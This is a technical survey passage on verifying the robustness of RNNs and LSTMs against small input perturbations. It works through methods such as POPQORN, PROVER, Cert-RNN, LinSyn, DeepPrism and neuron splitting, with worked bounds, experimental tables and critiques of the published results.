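2. At the second step, $r_2$ receives $x_1 - s_1 + x_2$. Since $s_1$ has a negative sign, its upper line gives the lower limit, which is 0.8. This is positive, so ReLU leaves the value unchanged. The input to $s_2$ is $x_1 + s_1 + x_2 - 1$, which the two lines for $s_1$ place between −0.2 and 0.3. The upper line for $s_2$ therefore has slope $0.3/0.5 = 0.6$, and $s_2 \le 0.6(x_1 + s_1 + x_2 - 1) + 0.12$.
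3. The margin $y$ contains $s_2$ with coefficient −1, so the upper line applies:
$$y \ge (x_1 - s_1 + x_2) - 0.6(x_1 + s_1 + x_2 - 1) - 0.12 - 0.58 = 0.4x_1 - 1.6s_1 + 0.4x_2 - 0.1$$
4. The coefficient of $s_1$ is also negative. Substituting its upper line gives
$$y \ge -0.4x_1 + 0.4x_2 + 0.62$$
5. At (1, 0) the right-hand side is 0.22. Moving each input by up to 0.1 can lower it by at most $0.1 \times (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.08$. The margin is at least 0.14, so 0.1 is a certified radius.

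Plain intervals fail at this radius because they allow $r_2$ to be as low as 0.7 while $s_2$ is as high as 0.3, which gives a margin of −0.18. These two values cannot occur together, since the first requires a small $x_2$ and the second a large one. The linear bound keeps each unit's dependence on $x_2$, so most of the effect of $x_2$ cancels.

### Searching for the largest radius

For a classifier with many classes, Ko and colleagues check whether the lower bound on the correct class's score is at least as high as the upper bound on every other class's score. The certified radius is the largest ρ for which this holds.

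That radius usually has no formula, because ρ multiplies the last term and also widens the ranges, which changes the slopes and intercepts of the lines. POPQORN therefore uses binary search and recomputes all the ranges, lines and bounds for each radius it tries.

In the example, the guaranteed margin is exactly $0.42 - 2.8\rho$. The first radius tried, 0.25, fails. Halving it to 0.125 succeeds with a margin of 0.07, then 0.1875 and 0.15625 fail and 0.140625 succeeds. Further tries converge to 0.15. Stopping early only makes the result less precise, because every radius that passed the check has its own complete proof.

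| Method, applied to the example | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.07 |
| Linear bounds, each class separately | 0.084 |
| Linear bounds on the difference between the classes | 0.15 |
| Largest radius at which class A really wins | 0.21 |

The second row applies the condition as Ko and colleagues state it. It combines the worst case for class A with the worst case for class B, even if no single input produces both. This repeats at the output the error that intervals introduce at every step. Zhang and colleagues note that bounding the difference between two scores directly gives a better result, as in the worked calculation. The choice of lines matters less here. With their rule for the lower ReLU line, the slope for $s_1$ would be 1 instead of 0, and the radius would be 0.14.

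Ko and colleagues ran the search on 12 networks that classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, seven of them simple RNNs and five LSTMs. The networks had 32, 64 or 128 hidden units and received each image as 4, 7 or 14 frames. These are the average certified radii for the networks with 32 units, when every pixel may change by up to ρ:

| Frames | Simple RNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0190 | 0.0202 |
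| 7 | 0.0131 | 0.0165 |
| 14 | 0.0083 | 0.0099 |

The certified radius falls by more than half between 4 and 14 frames, although the image contains the same pixels however it is divided. Networks that take more steps could be more fragile, but looser bounds probably account for most of the fall, since attacks on the same networks did not succeed with smaller changes at 14 frames than at 4.

### Changing one frame or one word

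Camera noise affects every frame, but someone who tampers with a sentence may replace only one word. Ko and colleagues therefore also certify changes to a single frame while the others stay fixed. Only that frame contributes a Hölder term to the final bound. The ranges are also narrower, so the lines fit better, but the verifier has to repeat the search for each frame.

In the worked example, the certified radius is 0.21 when only $x_1$ changes and 0.42 when only $x_2$ changes. Both equal the true values. The classifier is more sensitive to $x_1$ because raising $x_1$ above 1 activates $s_1$, which lowers $r_2$ and raises $s_2$ at the next step.

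Certificates for single frames do not cover changes to several frames at once. Lowering $x_1$ by 0.2 and $x_2$ by 0.3 keeps each change within the radius for that input, but together the changes reduce the margin to −0.08, and the classifier predicts class B. A sentence can therefore change class when two words change, even if each of its words has a certificate.

One experiment used LSTMs that recognise digits from pen strokes, where each frame records the pen's displacement from the previous point. Ko and colleagues calculated a radius for every point and drew the results as heat maps. The starting point of a "1" had a fairly large radius, which they explain by saying that where someone starts writing is only loosely connected to which digit they write. Later points tended to tolerate larger changes than earlier ones. In a "4", the radii were comparatively small near the end of the first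 stroke and the start of the second, where a shift changes the overall shape more.

They explain the difference between early and late points by noting that moving a point affects only the points after it. The method may also contribute to the pattern. It replaces each activation with lines, and a change to an early frame passes through more activations, so its bound accumulates more error even if the network is no more sensitive to that frame. A small certified radius can therefore come from a sensitive frame or a loose bound, and these cannot be distinguished from the heat maps.

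Another experiment used LSTMs that classify questions by the type of answer required. The three words with the smallest radii included "name" in a question about an entity and "mountain" in a question about a location. Ko and colleagues see this as a sign that the radii could help identify important words. The two examples are consistent with this, but the paper's main text does not measure how often the smallest radii fall on words that people would consider important.

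The radii for words are distances between vectors, because the network represents each word as a vector of numbers. The certificate covers every vector within the radius of the original word's vector, so it covers a replacement word only if that word's vector lies within the radius. Most vectors in this region don't correspond to any word.

### Gates and running time

In an LSTM, a gate product such as $s(v)\tanh(z)$ depends on two varying inputs, so Ko and colleagues bound it between two planes of the form $\alpha v + \beta z + \kappa$ instead of two lines. The sign of the coefficient again determines whether to use the upper or lower plane, and the rest of the backward substitution is unchanged. Each time step has three such products for every hidden unit. GRUs are handled similarly.

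Simple rules give good lines for tanh, but Ko and colleagues choose the planes by gradient descent, a method that improves a solution in many small steps. An LSTM with 32 hidden units and 14 frames needs up to 2,688 planes. These depend on the ranges, so the verifier must refit them for each radius it tries.

This makes the method slow on LSTMs. On a server with 16 Nvidia Tesla K80 GPUs, certifying 1,000 samples took about 4 hours with 4 frames and a day with 14, or roughly 4 and 23 minutes of GPU time per sample. The time grew about sixfold while the number of frames grew 3.5-fold. The experiments without LSTMs took about 10 hours in total on one Titan X GPU.

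This amount of computation is manageable for a fixed test set, because certification runs once after training. It would be a problem for a system that had to certify each input as it arrived. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) soon reported tighter bounds on the gate products with less computation.

### Robust inputs that fail to certify

The worked example also shows how the method can miss a true property. At ρ = 0.2, class A still wins everywhere in the box, with a smallest margin of 0.02, but the linear bound guarantees only that the margin is at least −0.14. The bound is lowest at the input (1.2, −0.2), where the network computes $s_2 = 0.2$ but the upper line allows 0.36. This difference of 0.16 accounts for the whole gap between the two margins.

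The upper line for $s_2$ cannot go below ReLU anywhere from −0.4 to 0.6, so it must pass well above ReLU near zero. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, identify ranges that cross zero as the main reason robust inputs fail to certify. They also point out that the error builds up through the recurrence. An upper line that is too high widens the range at the next step, where the lines then fit less well and add more error. A poor fit at the first step of a long sequence therefore does more harm than the same fit at the last.

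Lin and Hong divided some of these ranges into smaller cases and proved robustness for inputs on which POPQORN's bounds had failed, so those inputs were robust. *DiffRNN* (2020) provides similar evidence from the task of proving that two versions of a network give nearly the same output. On simple tanh RNNs, its method proved 598 of 600 such properties and POPQORN proved 478, so at least 120 of the properties that POPQORN failed to prove were true. DiffRNN's method bounds the difference between the networks directly, which helps for the same reason that bounding the difference between two class scores did in the example.

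## Certifying speech commands through LSTM gates

Faint noise added to a recording of "stop" can make a speech classifier label it "go". To rule this out for an LSTM, a verifier must enclose every gate product between two planes. POPQORN fits each plane by gradient descent, which is too slow for realistic speech networks. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Wonryong Ryou and colleagues, replaces gradient descent with a small linear program followed by an exact correction. Its verifier, PROVER, also covers the signal processing that turns a waveform into the network's input.

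### Surfaces without a safe tangent plane

Each hidden unit has three gate products. Two have the form $s(x)\tanh(y)$ and the third is $s(x)\,y$, where $s$ is the sigmoid. The verifier has ranges for $x$ and $y$, so for each product it has to bound a curved surface over a rectangle.

A tangent plane to a bowl-shaped surface lies below it and gives a valid lower bound, but neither gate product has that shape. For a fixed $x$, $s(x)\tanh(y)$ follows the tanh curve, which bends upwards for negative $y$ and downwards for positive $y$. The surface $s(x)\,y$ is a saddle at every point, so each of its tangent planes cuts through it. As a result, the rules for choosing lines in a simple RNN do not carry over, and no formula gives the best planes for the gate products.

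### Fitting a plane, then shifting it

PROVER looks for the lower plane $Ax + By + C$ that minimizes the volume between it and the surface. To be sound, the plane must stay below the surface at infinitely many points. PROVER first enforces this at only 100 random points, which gives a linear program with three unknowns.

Take $s(x)\tanh(y)$ with $x$ between −2 and 2 and $y$ between −1 and 1. To keep the calculation short, suppose the sample consists of the four corners:

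| $x$ | $y$ | Height of the surface |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1 | −0.091 |
| −2 | 1 | 0.091 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.671 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.671 |

1. A plane's average height over a rectangle is its height at the centre, here $C$, so the program makes $C$ as large as possible. The centre height is also the average of the heights at two opposite corners. The surface heights at (2, −1) and (−2, 1) average −0.290, so $C$ cannot be higher. One solution is $-0.145x + 0.091y - 0.290$, which touches the surface at three corners.
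2. The plane may still rise above the surface between the corners. Let $F$ be the surface height minus the plane height. Along the side $y = -1$, the partial derivative of $F$ with respect to $x$ is $-0.762\,s(x)(1-s(x)) + 0.145$. It is zero when $s(x)(1-s(x)) = 0.190$, which happens at $x = \pm 1.07$. At $x = 1.07$, $F$ is −0.031, so the plane is too high there.
3. The same check on the other sides and in the interior finds no larger violation. Lowering the plane by 0.031 gives $-0.145x + 0.091y - 0.321$, which is sound over the whole rectangle.

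The correction is exact because a smooth function on a rectangle can reach its minimum only at a corner, at a point on a side where the derivative along that side is zero, or at an interior point where both partial derivatives are zero. Each side has at most two points where the derivative along it is zero. In the interior, the two equations combine into a quartic in $s(x)$, which has at most four solutions. PROVER therefore evaluates $F$ at 16 points at most. The other product, $s(x)\,y$, requires fewer evaluations because it is a saddle and has no interior minimum.

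More sample points bring the fitted plane closer to the best one. In this example the best sound plane has a centre height of −0.290, and the plane fitted using only the corners is 0.031 looser there.

### Letting the property choose the plane

Minimising the volume can leave several planes equally good. Two others are sound over the same rectangle and have equal centre heights:

$$P = -0.08x + 0.22y - 0.291, \qquad Q = -0.01x + 0.36y - 0.291$$

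Which of them is more useful depends on how the rest of the network uses the product. Let $z = s(x)\tanh(y)$, and suppose the verifier has to prove that one of these margins is positive:

| Margin | Guaranteed minimum with $P$ | Guaranteed minimum with $Q$ |
|---|---|---|
| $z + 0.1x - 0.25y + 0.5$ | 0.139 | −0.081 |
| $z + 0.01x - 0.36y + 0.5$ | −0.071 | 0.209 |

Each plane can be used to prove one property but not the other, so a rule that selects a plane based only on the surface cannot choose correctly for both.

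PROVER therefore prepares five candidate planes for every lower bound and five for every upper bound. One comes from sampling the whole rectangle. The other four come from sampling the triangles on either side of each diagonal, but PROVER still makes each plane sound over the whole rectangle. Any weighted average of the candidates for the same bound is also sound if the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, because an average of heights below the surface is also below it, and the same holds for heights above.

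The weights start at random values. PROVER uses backward substitution to compute a guaranteed margin between the correct class and one wrong class, then adjusts all the weights by gradient descent to increase it. It continues until the margin is positive or 100 rounds have passed, then repeats the process for the next wrong class. Poor weights may leave the property unproved, but they can't produce a false certificate.

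### From the waveform to the network

In PROVER's speech experiments, the attacker can change each sample of the recorded waveform by up to ρ. The LSTM receives the output of a preprocessing program, which first cuts the recording into short frames, subtracts 0.97 times the previous sample from each sample, fades out the edges of each frame and applies a Fourier transform. These steps only multiply the samples by fixed numbers and add the results, so PROVER combines them into one matrix without losing precision.

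The program then squares the real and imaginary parts to obtain the power at each frequency. It adds up the power in ten bands, spaced to imitate human hearing, and takes the logarithm of each total. Only the squares and logarithms need approximate bounds.

For a value $v$ between $l$ and $u$, the chord lies above the square and the tangent at the midpoint lies below it:

$$(l+u)v - \left(\frac{l+u}{2}\right)^2 \le v^2 \le (l+u)v - lu$$

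For $v$ between 1 and 3, this gives a lower line of $4v - 4$ and an upper line of $4v - 3$. Between 1 and 4, however, the lower line is $5v - 6.25$, which equals −1.25 at $v = 1$. Power cannot be negative, and the logarithm of a negative number is undefined. PROVER therefore replaces the line with a tangent near $v = 2$, approximately $4v - 4$, that stays slightly above zero at $v = 1$. If the range of $v$ includes zero, PROVER uses zero as the lower bound.

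The logarithm bends the other way, so the chord gives the lower bound and the midpoint tangent gives the upper one:

$$\log l + \frac{v-l}{u-l}\log\frac{u}{l} \le \log v \le \frac{2v}{l+u} - 1 + \log\frac{l+u}{2}$$

When Ryou and colleagues replaced these lines with intervals, the share of spoken digits that the single-plane version certified fell from 86% to 61% at a noise level of −90 decibels, and from 70% to 20% at −80 decibels. Intervals discard the relationship between frequency bands that depend on the same samples, and precise gate planes later in the network cannot restore it.

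### Certified noise levels

The noise levels are relative to the loudest sample in the recording, and every 20 decibels is a factor of ten in amplitude. At −80 decibels, each sample may change by up to one ten-thousandth of that peak.

The digit classifier has two LSTM layers of 32 units, preceded by 40 ReLU units. It reads about 15 frames per recording and classifies 83.6% of the digits correctly. A larger classifier has two layers of 50 units and recognises 35 one-word commands with 80% accuracy. The share of recordings certified as robust is calculated only among those the network classifies correctly.

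| Noise level | Largest change, as a share of the peak | Digits, single planes | Commands, averaged planes |
|---|---|---|---|
| −110 dB | 0.0003% | – | 75% |
| −100 dB | 0.001% | – | 46% |
| −90 dB | 0.003% | 86% | – |
| −80 dB | 0.01% | 70% | – |

At −70 decibels, averaging the planes certified twice as many digits as using single planes. The commands are harder partly because PROVER has to rule out 34 wrong classes for each recording instead of nine. The 46% certified at −100 decibels is about 37% of all commands when recordings the network gets wrong are included.

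The certified changes are very small. 16-bit audio divides the range from silence to maximum amplitude into 32,768 steps, so one step is about −90 decibels relative to the maximum. At −100 decibels, the permitted change is at most a third of a step, which a 16-bit recording cannot store. The digit results at −80 decibels are more meaningful because they allow changes of up to about three steps in a recording that uses the full range. The experiments show that a verifier can handle the whole computation from waveform to answer, but they do not establish that the command classifier tolerates audible noise.

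### Depth costs less than length

Ryou and colleagues also tested PROVER on handwritten digits, which the LSTM reads as a sequence of image slices. With seven slices per image, 32 hidden units and only the first slice changed, POPQORN took 2,160 seconds per image, while PROVER took 65 seconds with single planes and 348 with averaged ones. Both versions of PROVER certified larger radii than POPQORN for every slice, although the comparison covered only ten images.

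A further experiment allowed every pixel in every slice to change by ρ = 0.01:

| Frames | Units per layer | Layers | Certified, single planes | Certified, averaged planes | Time with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 89% | 91% | 14.5 s |
| 4 | 32 | 2 | 73% | 92% | 29.1 s |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 65% | 95% | 43.1 s |
| 4 | 64 | 1 | 92% | 93% | 27.0 s |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 95% | 95% | 52.4 s |
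| 7 | 32 | 1 | 56% | 63% | 32.1 s |

With single planes, the certified share falls as layers are stacked, because each layer adds approximation error. Averaging removes this decline. Ryou and colleagues suggest that a deeper network gives the optimiser more weights to adjust and so more ways to find a proof. Going from four frames to seven also adds weights, but it reduced the certified share to 63% even with averaging, which this explanation does not account for.

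The largest network in the PROVER experiments has four layers of 256 units and recognises six human activities from motion sensors. PROVER needed less time on it than on the speech networks because there were only five wrong classes to rule out.

### Formulas for parallel planes

A verifier can also use plane formulas derived in advance instead of fitting the planes. *Cert-RNN* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2021) gives formulas for nine cases of $s(x)\tanh(y)$ and three of $s(x)\,y$, depending on which ranges include zero.

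Cert-RNN represents the possible hidden states as a zonotope. Each value is a centre plus multiples of noise terms between −1 and 1, and two units that share a noise term stay correlated. To keep this form, the upper and lower planes around a gate product must be parallel, and half the gap between them becomes the coefficient of a new noise term. For the rectangle in the worked example, the formulas give planes of about $0.381y - 0.290$ and $0.381y + 0.290$. The volume between them is almost exactly the smallest possible, so requiring parallel planes loosens the bounds very little here. However, it prevents choosing different slopes for different properties.

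Du and colleagues report that their certified radius was on average 1.86 times POPQORN's. That figure comes from a simple RNN with two frames, which has no gate products. The gains on LSTMs with 32 hidden units were smaller:

| Frames | POPQORN radius | Cert-RNN radius | POPQORN time | Cert-RNN time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0152 | 0.0187 | 47 min | 2.7 min |
| 2 | 0.0147 | 0.0176 | 150 min | 8.4 min |
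| 4 | 0.0093 | 0.0095 | 552 min | 29 min |
| 7 | 0.0054 | 0.0056 | 1,523 min | 91 min |

Cert-RNN's radius advantage shrinks from 23% with one frame to 4% with seven, but it remains about 17 to 19 times faster, so its main contribution on LSTMs is speed. Each radius applies to changes in one frame at a time, and each sample's result is the smallest radius among its frames.

Du and colleagues attribute the larger radii to the correlations that zonotopes preserve, which they say POPQORN's interval arithmetic loses. This explanation is incomplete because POPQORN's backward substitution also preserves linear relationships between units.

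The comparison with a simpler version of the method is more informative. The simpler version bounds the sigmoid and tanh separately, then bounds the product of the results. With one frame, it reached a radius of 0.0132, compared with 0.0187 when the formulas treated the gate product as a single surface. With seven frames, the figures were 0.0031 and 0.0056, so the relative benefit was greater for the longer sequence.

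### Planes for any activation function

Cert-RNN's formulas and PROVER's correction both depend on the exact form of the gates. *LinSyn* (Paulsen and Wang, 2022) automates the procedure for any activation function a user can write down. It also fits a candidate plane to sample points with a linear program. It then estimates the largest violation with a general numerical search and shifts the plane by that amount plus a small safety margin.

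The search could miss the worst point, so LinSyn uses a solver called dReal to prove that no violation remains. dReal computes an interval for the gap between plane and surface, and divides the rectangle into smaller pieces wherever the interval is too wide to tell whether the bound holds. If the proof fails, LinSyn moves the plane by another $10^{-6}$ and repeats the check. Computing a pair of bounds usually takes less than a hundredth of a second.

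The experiments used LSTMs with 64 hidden units that classify film reviews as positive or negative. Only the vector for the first word could change, by up to 0.04 in each coordinate.

| LSTM | AutoLiRPA | LinSyn |
|---|---|---|
| Standard sigmoid and tanh | 93% certified, 37 s | 91% certified, 1,074 s |
| Log-log activation | 16% certified, 1,072 s | 82% certified, 2,859 s |

AutoLiRPA is a general verifier that breaks a function into simple operations and bounds each one. On the standard LSTM, it did slightly better than LinSyn and was 29 times faster. In a separate comparison, POPQORN certified 93% and LinSyn 90%. Paulsen and Wang explain that the two inputs to an ordinary gate product are separate variables, so bounding the factors one at a time loses little precision. LinSyn's large gain came with the log-log activation, a sigmoid-like curve that forecasters use.

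This seems to conflict with Cert-RNN's finding that separate bounds are much worse, but the settings differ in several ways. AutoLiRPA's planes need not be parallel, and when every method certifies at least 90% on a task, there is little room to show a difference. Together, the results suggest that treating the product as a whole matters more when the perturbation is close to the limit of what the verifier can certify.

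### DeepPrism's flatter planes

The most recent of these methods, DeepPrism, concerns the tie between planes $P$ and $Q$. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) present it in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*. They consider the solid between the lower and upper planes, with sides rising from the edges of the rectangle. Its volume is the rectangle's area multiplied by the distance between the planes at the centre. DeepPrism is designed to keep both the volume and the surface area small.

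The surface area involves square roots, so DeepPrism replaces it with a measure of tilt. This adds up, for all four corners of each plane, the difference between the corner's height and the height at the plane's centre. The linear program then minimises

$$w \cdot \text{centre distance} + (1-w)\cdot\text{total tilt}$$

under the constraint that the planes lie on the correct sides of the surface at sampled points. An offset like PROVER's makes them sound between those points. Lin and colleagues tried every $w$ in steps of 0.001 and chose 0.674, which gave the largest average margin.

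In the worked example, $P$ has a tilt of 0.88 and $Q$ a tilt of 1.44, so DeepPrism would choose $P$. With $P$, it would prove the first margin in the table but not the second. Flatness is a reasonable rule of thumb because smaller slopes pass on less of the uncertainty in $x$ and $y$, but like volume, it doesn't depend on the property being checked.

Lin and colleagues present choosing the two planes jointly as an advantage over PROVER, which fits them separately. But each term in the published objective involves only one of the planes, so solving for both at once gives the same planes as solving for each separately and saves only one call to the solver.

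The paper does not discuss that, for any $w$ below 2/3, the formula always selects a horizontal plane, which is equivalent to an interval bound. Suppose we take a horizontal plane at the lowest point of the surface and tilt it until its lowest corner is a distance $d$ below its centre. Soundness allows the centre to rise by at most $d$, while the total tilt increases by at least $2d$, so when $w$ is below 2/3 the penalty for tilting outweighs the gain from raising the centre. The chosen value of 0.674 is barely above this threshold. The paper's introduction describes a different second term, the distance from the highest point of the upper plane to the lowest point of the lower plane, and that version has no such threshold. It is unclear which version produced the results.

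### What DeepPrism certified

DeepPrism certified far more images of handwritten digits than PROVER did at ρ = 0.012, when every frame could be perturbed and each bound used one plane. RNN-Guard, published in 2023, uses an extension of zonotopes.

| Frames | Units per layer | Layers | RNN-Guard | PROVER | DeepPrism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 40% | 45% | 83% |
| 4 | 32 | 2 | 25% | 49% | 68% |
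| 4 | 32 | 3 | 20% | 25% | 59% |
| 4 | 64 | 1 | 53% | 81% | 88% |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 62% | 86% | 93% |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 7% | 14% | 53% |

DeepPrism took between 1.8 and 6.2 seconds per image, slightly longer than PROVER. When two planes tie in volume, PROVER's linear program does not favor the flatter one, which may explain part of DeepPrism's advantage.

These gains are over PROVER's weaker version. DeepPrism's single planes certified 68% of images at a radius of 0.012 on a network with four frames and two layers of 32 units. Ryou and colleagues had already certified 89% at a larger radius, 0.013, on a network of the same shape by using averaged planes.

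Lin and colleagues also combined DeepPrism's planes by gradient descent, as PROVER does, and tried different ways of dividing the rectangle. The last column below uses 16 smaller rectangles, so the optimiser can choose among 17 planes for each bound. For the film reviews, the noise level is the largest change to each coordinate of the word vectors.

| Task | Noise level | PROVER, single planes | DeepPrism, single planes | DeepPrism, 16 parts |
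|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits | −90 dB | 86% | 88% | 91% |
| Spoken digits | −80 dB | 70% | 72% | 85% |
| Speech commands | −100 dB | 44% | 46% | 67% |
| Speech commands | −90 dB | 14% | 14% | 30% |
| Speech commands | −80 dB | 3% | 3% | 6% |
| Film reviews | 0.05 | 77% | 84% | 95% |
| Film reviews | 0.07 | 48% | 59% | 88% |
| Film reviews | 0.09 | 27% | 28% | 69% |
| Film reviews | 0.11 | 11% | 16% | 54% |

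On speech, DeepPrism's single planes add at most two percentage points in this table. Dividing the rectangle more finely helps far more. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that once gradient descent combines the planes, the difference between PROVER's and DeepPrism's planes is not significant. Most of the improvement in the last column therefore probably comes from the larger choice of planes, which PROVER could adopt too.

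The finer division takes much longer. On an Nvidia 4090 graphics card, DeepPrism's single planes took about 15 seconds per command and 21 per spoken digit, while PROVER's took about 18 and 22. With 16 parts, the times rose to between 458 and 682 seconds for commands and between 236 and 292 for digits. PROVER's division into four triangles, applied to DeepPrism's planes, took roughly half as long as the division into 16 parts.

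Some of the published figures need checking. The five scores reported for RNN-Guard on the spoken digits are the same as those on the film reviews, in the same order. Several series of running times for the handwritten digits are also identical to the hundredth of a second across different networks and divisions, which suggests copying errors.

How much the extra planes help depends on the network. With four frames and two layers, replacing the four triangles with 16 rectangles raised the certified share from 20% to 64% at ρ = 0.020. With one layer, the share stayed at 23%. On the seven-frame network, it rose from 20% to 32% at ρ = 0.014 and from 6% to 10% at ρ = 0.017.

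## Splitting hidden neurons when a long sequence fails to certify

When linear bounds fail to certify a robust input, a verifier can look for better bounding planes, as PROVER and DeepPrism do, or divide the problem into cases. Lin and Hong do the latter with branch-and-bound, splitting the range of a hidden neuron's input in two and verifying each part separately. In small networks with short sequences, this certifies many of the inputs that linear bounds could not, but in wide networks with long sequences it certifies very few of them.

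Splitting targets neurons whose input range crosses zero, because their lines fit poorly and the resulting error loosens the bounds at every later step.

### Two splits in a two-unit network

The network certified by hand earlier has two hidden units, $r$ and $s$, and class A's margin is $y = r_2 - s_2 - 0.58$. When each input can move by up to ρ = 0.2 around (1, 0), the margin is always at least 0.02, but the linear bounds guarantee only that it is at least −0.14. The pre-activation of $s$ can cross zero at both steps, ranging from −0.2 to 0.2 at the first and from −0.4 to 0.6 at the second.

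Suppose the verifier splits $s_1$ at zero. This unit receives $x_1 - 1$, so the split divides the permitted inputs at $x_1 = 1$.

1. In the negative branch, $x_1$ is at most 1 and $s_1$ is exactly 0. The input to $s_2$ now runs only from −0.4 to 0.2, and the linear bounds guarantee a margin of 0.02. This branch certifies.
2. In the positive branch, $x_1$ is at least 1 and $s_1$ is exactly $x_1 - 1$. The input to $s_2$ runs from −0.2 to 0.6, and the guaranteed margin is −0.08. This is better than −0.14 but still not a proof.
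3. The verifier therefore splits $s_2$ inside the positive branch. If $s_2$ is 0, the margin is $0.42 + x_2$, which is at least 0.22. If $s_2$ is positive, the margin is $2.42 - 2x_1$, which is at least 0.02.

The three remaining cases cover every permitted input, and class A scores highest in all of them. The lowest of the three bounds, 0.02, equals the true minimum, so splitting has removed all of the approximation error.

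The verifier must certify both branches of a split, because each covers only some of the inputs. If either branch still fails when the verifier runs out of splits, the answer is "unknown".

### Curved activations

Splitting a ReLU at zero lets the verifier represent it exactly, because the function is a straight line on each side. A tanh is curved on both sides, so the verifier still has to bound it between two lines in each branch. For inputs between −3 and 3, splitting at zero reduces the average gap between the tightest lines from about 0.65 to 0.41 for a tanh, and from 1.5 to zero for a ReLU.

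Zero may also be the wrong place to split a tanh. Suppose the input runs from −0.2 to 3. The tightest pair of lines encloses an area of 1.56. Splitting at zero reduces the total area only to 1.22, because most of the bend lies between 0 and 3 and stays in one piece. Splitting at 1 reduces it to 0.29. Lin and Hong give a rule for choosing the split point that minimizes the total area, and they use that point instead of zero for the sigmoid and tanh gates in their LSTM tests.

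### Choosing five neurons

A network with 128 hidden units that reads 45 steps has 5,760 hidden values. Splitting $n$ of them in every branch produces $2^n$ cases, so splitting 30 gives about a billion. Lin and colleagues avoid this growth in DeepPrism by averaging the planes from each part of a gate's rectangle into one bound, which leaves a single case to check. Lin and Hong limit the growth by allowing only five candidate neurons and at most 31 splits. A full tree that splits five neurons in turn uses $1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31$ splits and ends in 32 cases.

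The program chooses five hidden neurons to split using attribution scores, which estimate how much each neuron contributes to the network's output. The scores come from a gradient-based form of SHAP, a method for dividing an output among the quantities that produced it. The program draws random inputs within the perturbation radius and compares each neuron's value on them with its value on the original input. Each score is roughly the difference multiplied by the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to that neuron. The program then discards neurons whose range does not cross zero, keeps the five with the largest absolute scores, and sorts them by time step.

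The verifier splits the earliest candidate first because a split changes the bounds only at later steps. After each split, it recomputes those bounds. If a later candidate's range no longer crosses zero, that candidate doesn't need to be split.

Splitting the earliest neurons first does not always save work. In the two-unit network, splitting $s_2$ alone would have proved the property at ρ = 0.2, because it raises the certified radius from 0.15 to the true limit of 0.21. Splitting $s_1$ alone raises it only to 0.168. Most of the error in this short example arises at the second step, so an early split prevents little later error.

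The scores also measure a neuron's influence on the output, which differs slightly from how much splitting it would help the verifier. A ReLU whose input runs from −0.001 to 3, for example, can strongly influence the output, but its lines already fit almost perfectly, so splitting it would achieve almost nothing. Lin and Hong found that the time needed to compute the scores increases steadily with sequence length. They did not compare the scores with another way of choosing neurons, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the scores and how much from splitting any five neurons that cross zero.

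The pseudocode also wastes part of the budget when only one branch of a split fails, because it then splits both branches, including the one the verifier has already proved.

### Length and width

Lin and Hong trained simple RNNs with 16 to 128 hidden units on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, and on a dataset of pen strokes from handwritten digits. They cut each photograph into 8 to 32 pieces, and the pen-stroke sequences had 30 to 45 steps. They used the first 50 samples from each dataset and allowed the input at every step to change by up to ρ in Euclidean length.

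For each sample, they raised ρ from 0.005 in steps of 0.001 until POPQORN's bounds failed. They then tried refinement at that radius and counted the sample as recovered if refinement certified it. The table shows how many samples refinement recovered for two network widths. POPQORN's bounds failed on all 50 samples unless the table gives a smaller total.

| Data | Steps | ReLU, 16 units | ReLU, 64 units | Tanh, 16 units | Tanh, 64 units |
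|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 8 | 24 of 43 | 32 | 35 | 30 |
| Photographs | 12 | 16 of 47 | 26 | 34 | 15 |
| Photographs | 24 | 16 | 12 | 21 | 11 |
| Photographs | 32 | 18 | 12 | 16 | 4 |
| Pen strokes | 30 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 9 |
| Pen strokes | 35 | 15 | 6 | 21 | 4 |
| Pen strokes | 40 | 13 | 7 | 22 | 2 |
| Pen strokes | 45 | 5 | 3 | 16 | 6 |

Refinement recovered 35 of 50 samples in a tanh network with 16 units and 8 steps, but only one in a tanh network with 128 units and 45 steps. The networks also differ in width and training data, so the drop is not due to length alone. On the pen strokes, increasing the length from 30 to 45 steps with 16 tanh units reduced the count from 30 samples to 16. Increasing the width from 16 to 128 units at 30 steps reduced it from 30 samples to 3. At 128 units, the counts for the four stroke lengths were 3, 0, 0 and 1. On the photographs, increasing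 the length reduced the count more than increasing the width. It fell from 35 to 16 between 8 and 32 steps with 16 tanh units, but only from 35 to 25 between 16 and 128 units at 8 steps. Lin and Hong consider length the dominant factor overall.

The fixed budget could explain both trends. Five neurons are about 4% of the hidden values in a network with 16 units and 8 steps, but less than 0.1% with 128 units and 45 steps. Splitting them leaves the rest of the error in place. Lin and Hong likewise attribute the fall with length to the fixed number of splits, which removes a smaller fraction of the accumulated error as sequences get longer.

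The activation function also mattered, and its effect depended on width. With 12-step photographs, refinement recovered more samples for tanh than for ReLU at 16 units (34 against 16), but fewer at 128 units (11 against 22). Lin and Hong suggest that tightening a few influential curves can decide the result in a narrow network, while making the chosen neurons exact helps more in a wide one.

Small differences in the table are weak evidence because the scores depend on random samples. For the 64-unit tanh network, the count rises from 2 to 6 between 40 and 45 steps, though there is no reason to expect a longer sequence to be easier. Lin and Hong acknowledge that testing several trained copies of each network would give a better idea of the variation.

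### What a recovered sample gains

A sample can count as recovered after a very small improvement. If POPQORN's bounds certify it at ρ = 0.020 and fail at 0.021, refinement only has to succeed at 0.021, and this counts as much as doubling the radius. The counts therefore measure how often splitting helps, but not how much it increases the certified radius.

A sample that fails at 0.005, the first radius tried, may have bounds that are far from certifying it. If such failures were more common on long sequences, they would lower the recovery rate there even if splitting were just as effective. The recovery counts alone are not enough to separate this effect from that of the limited budget.

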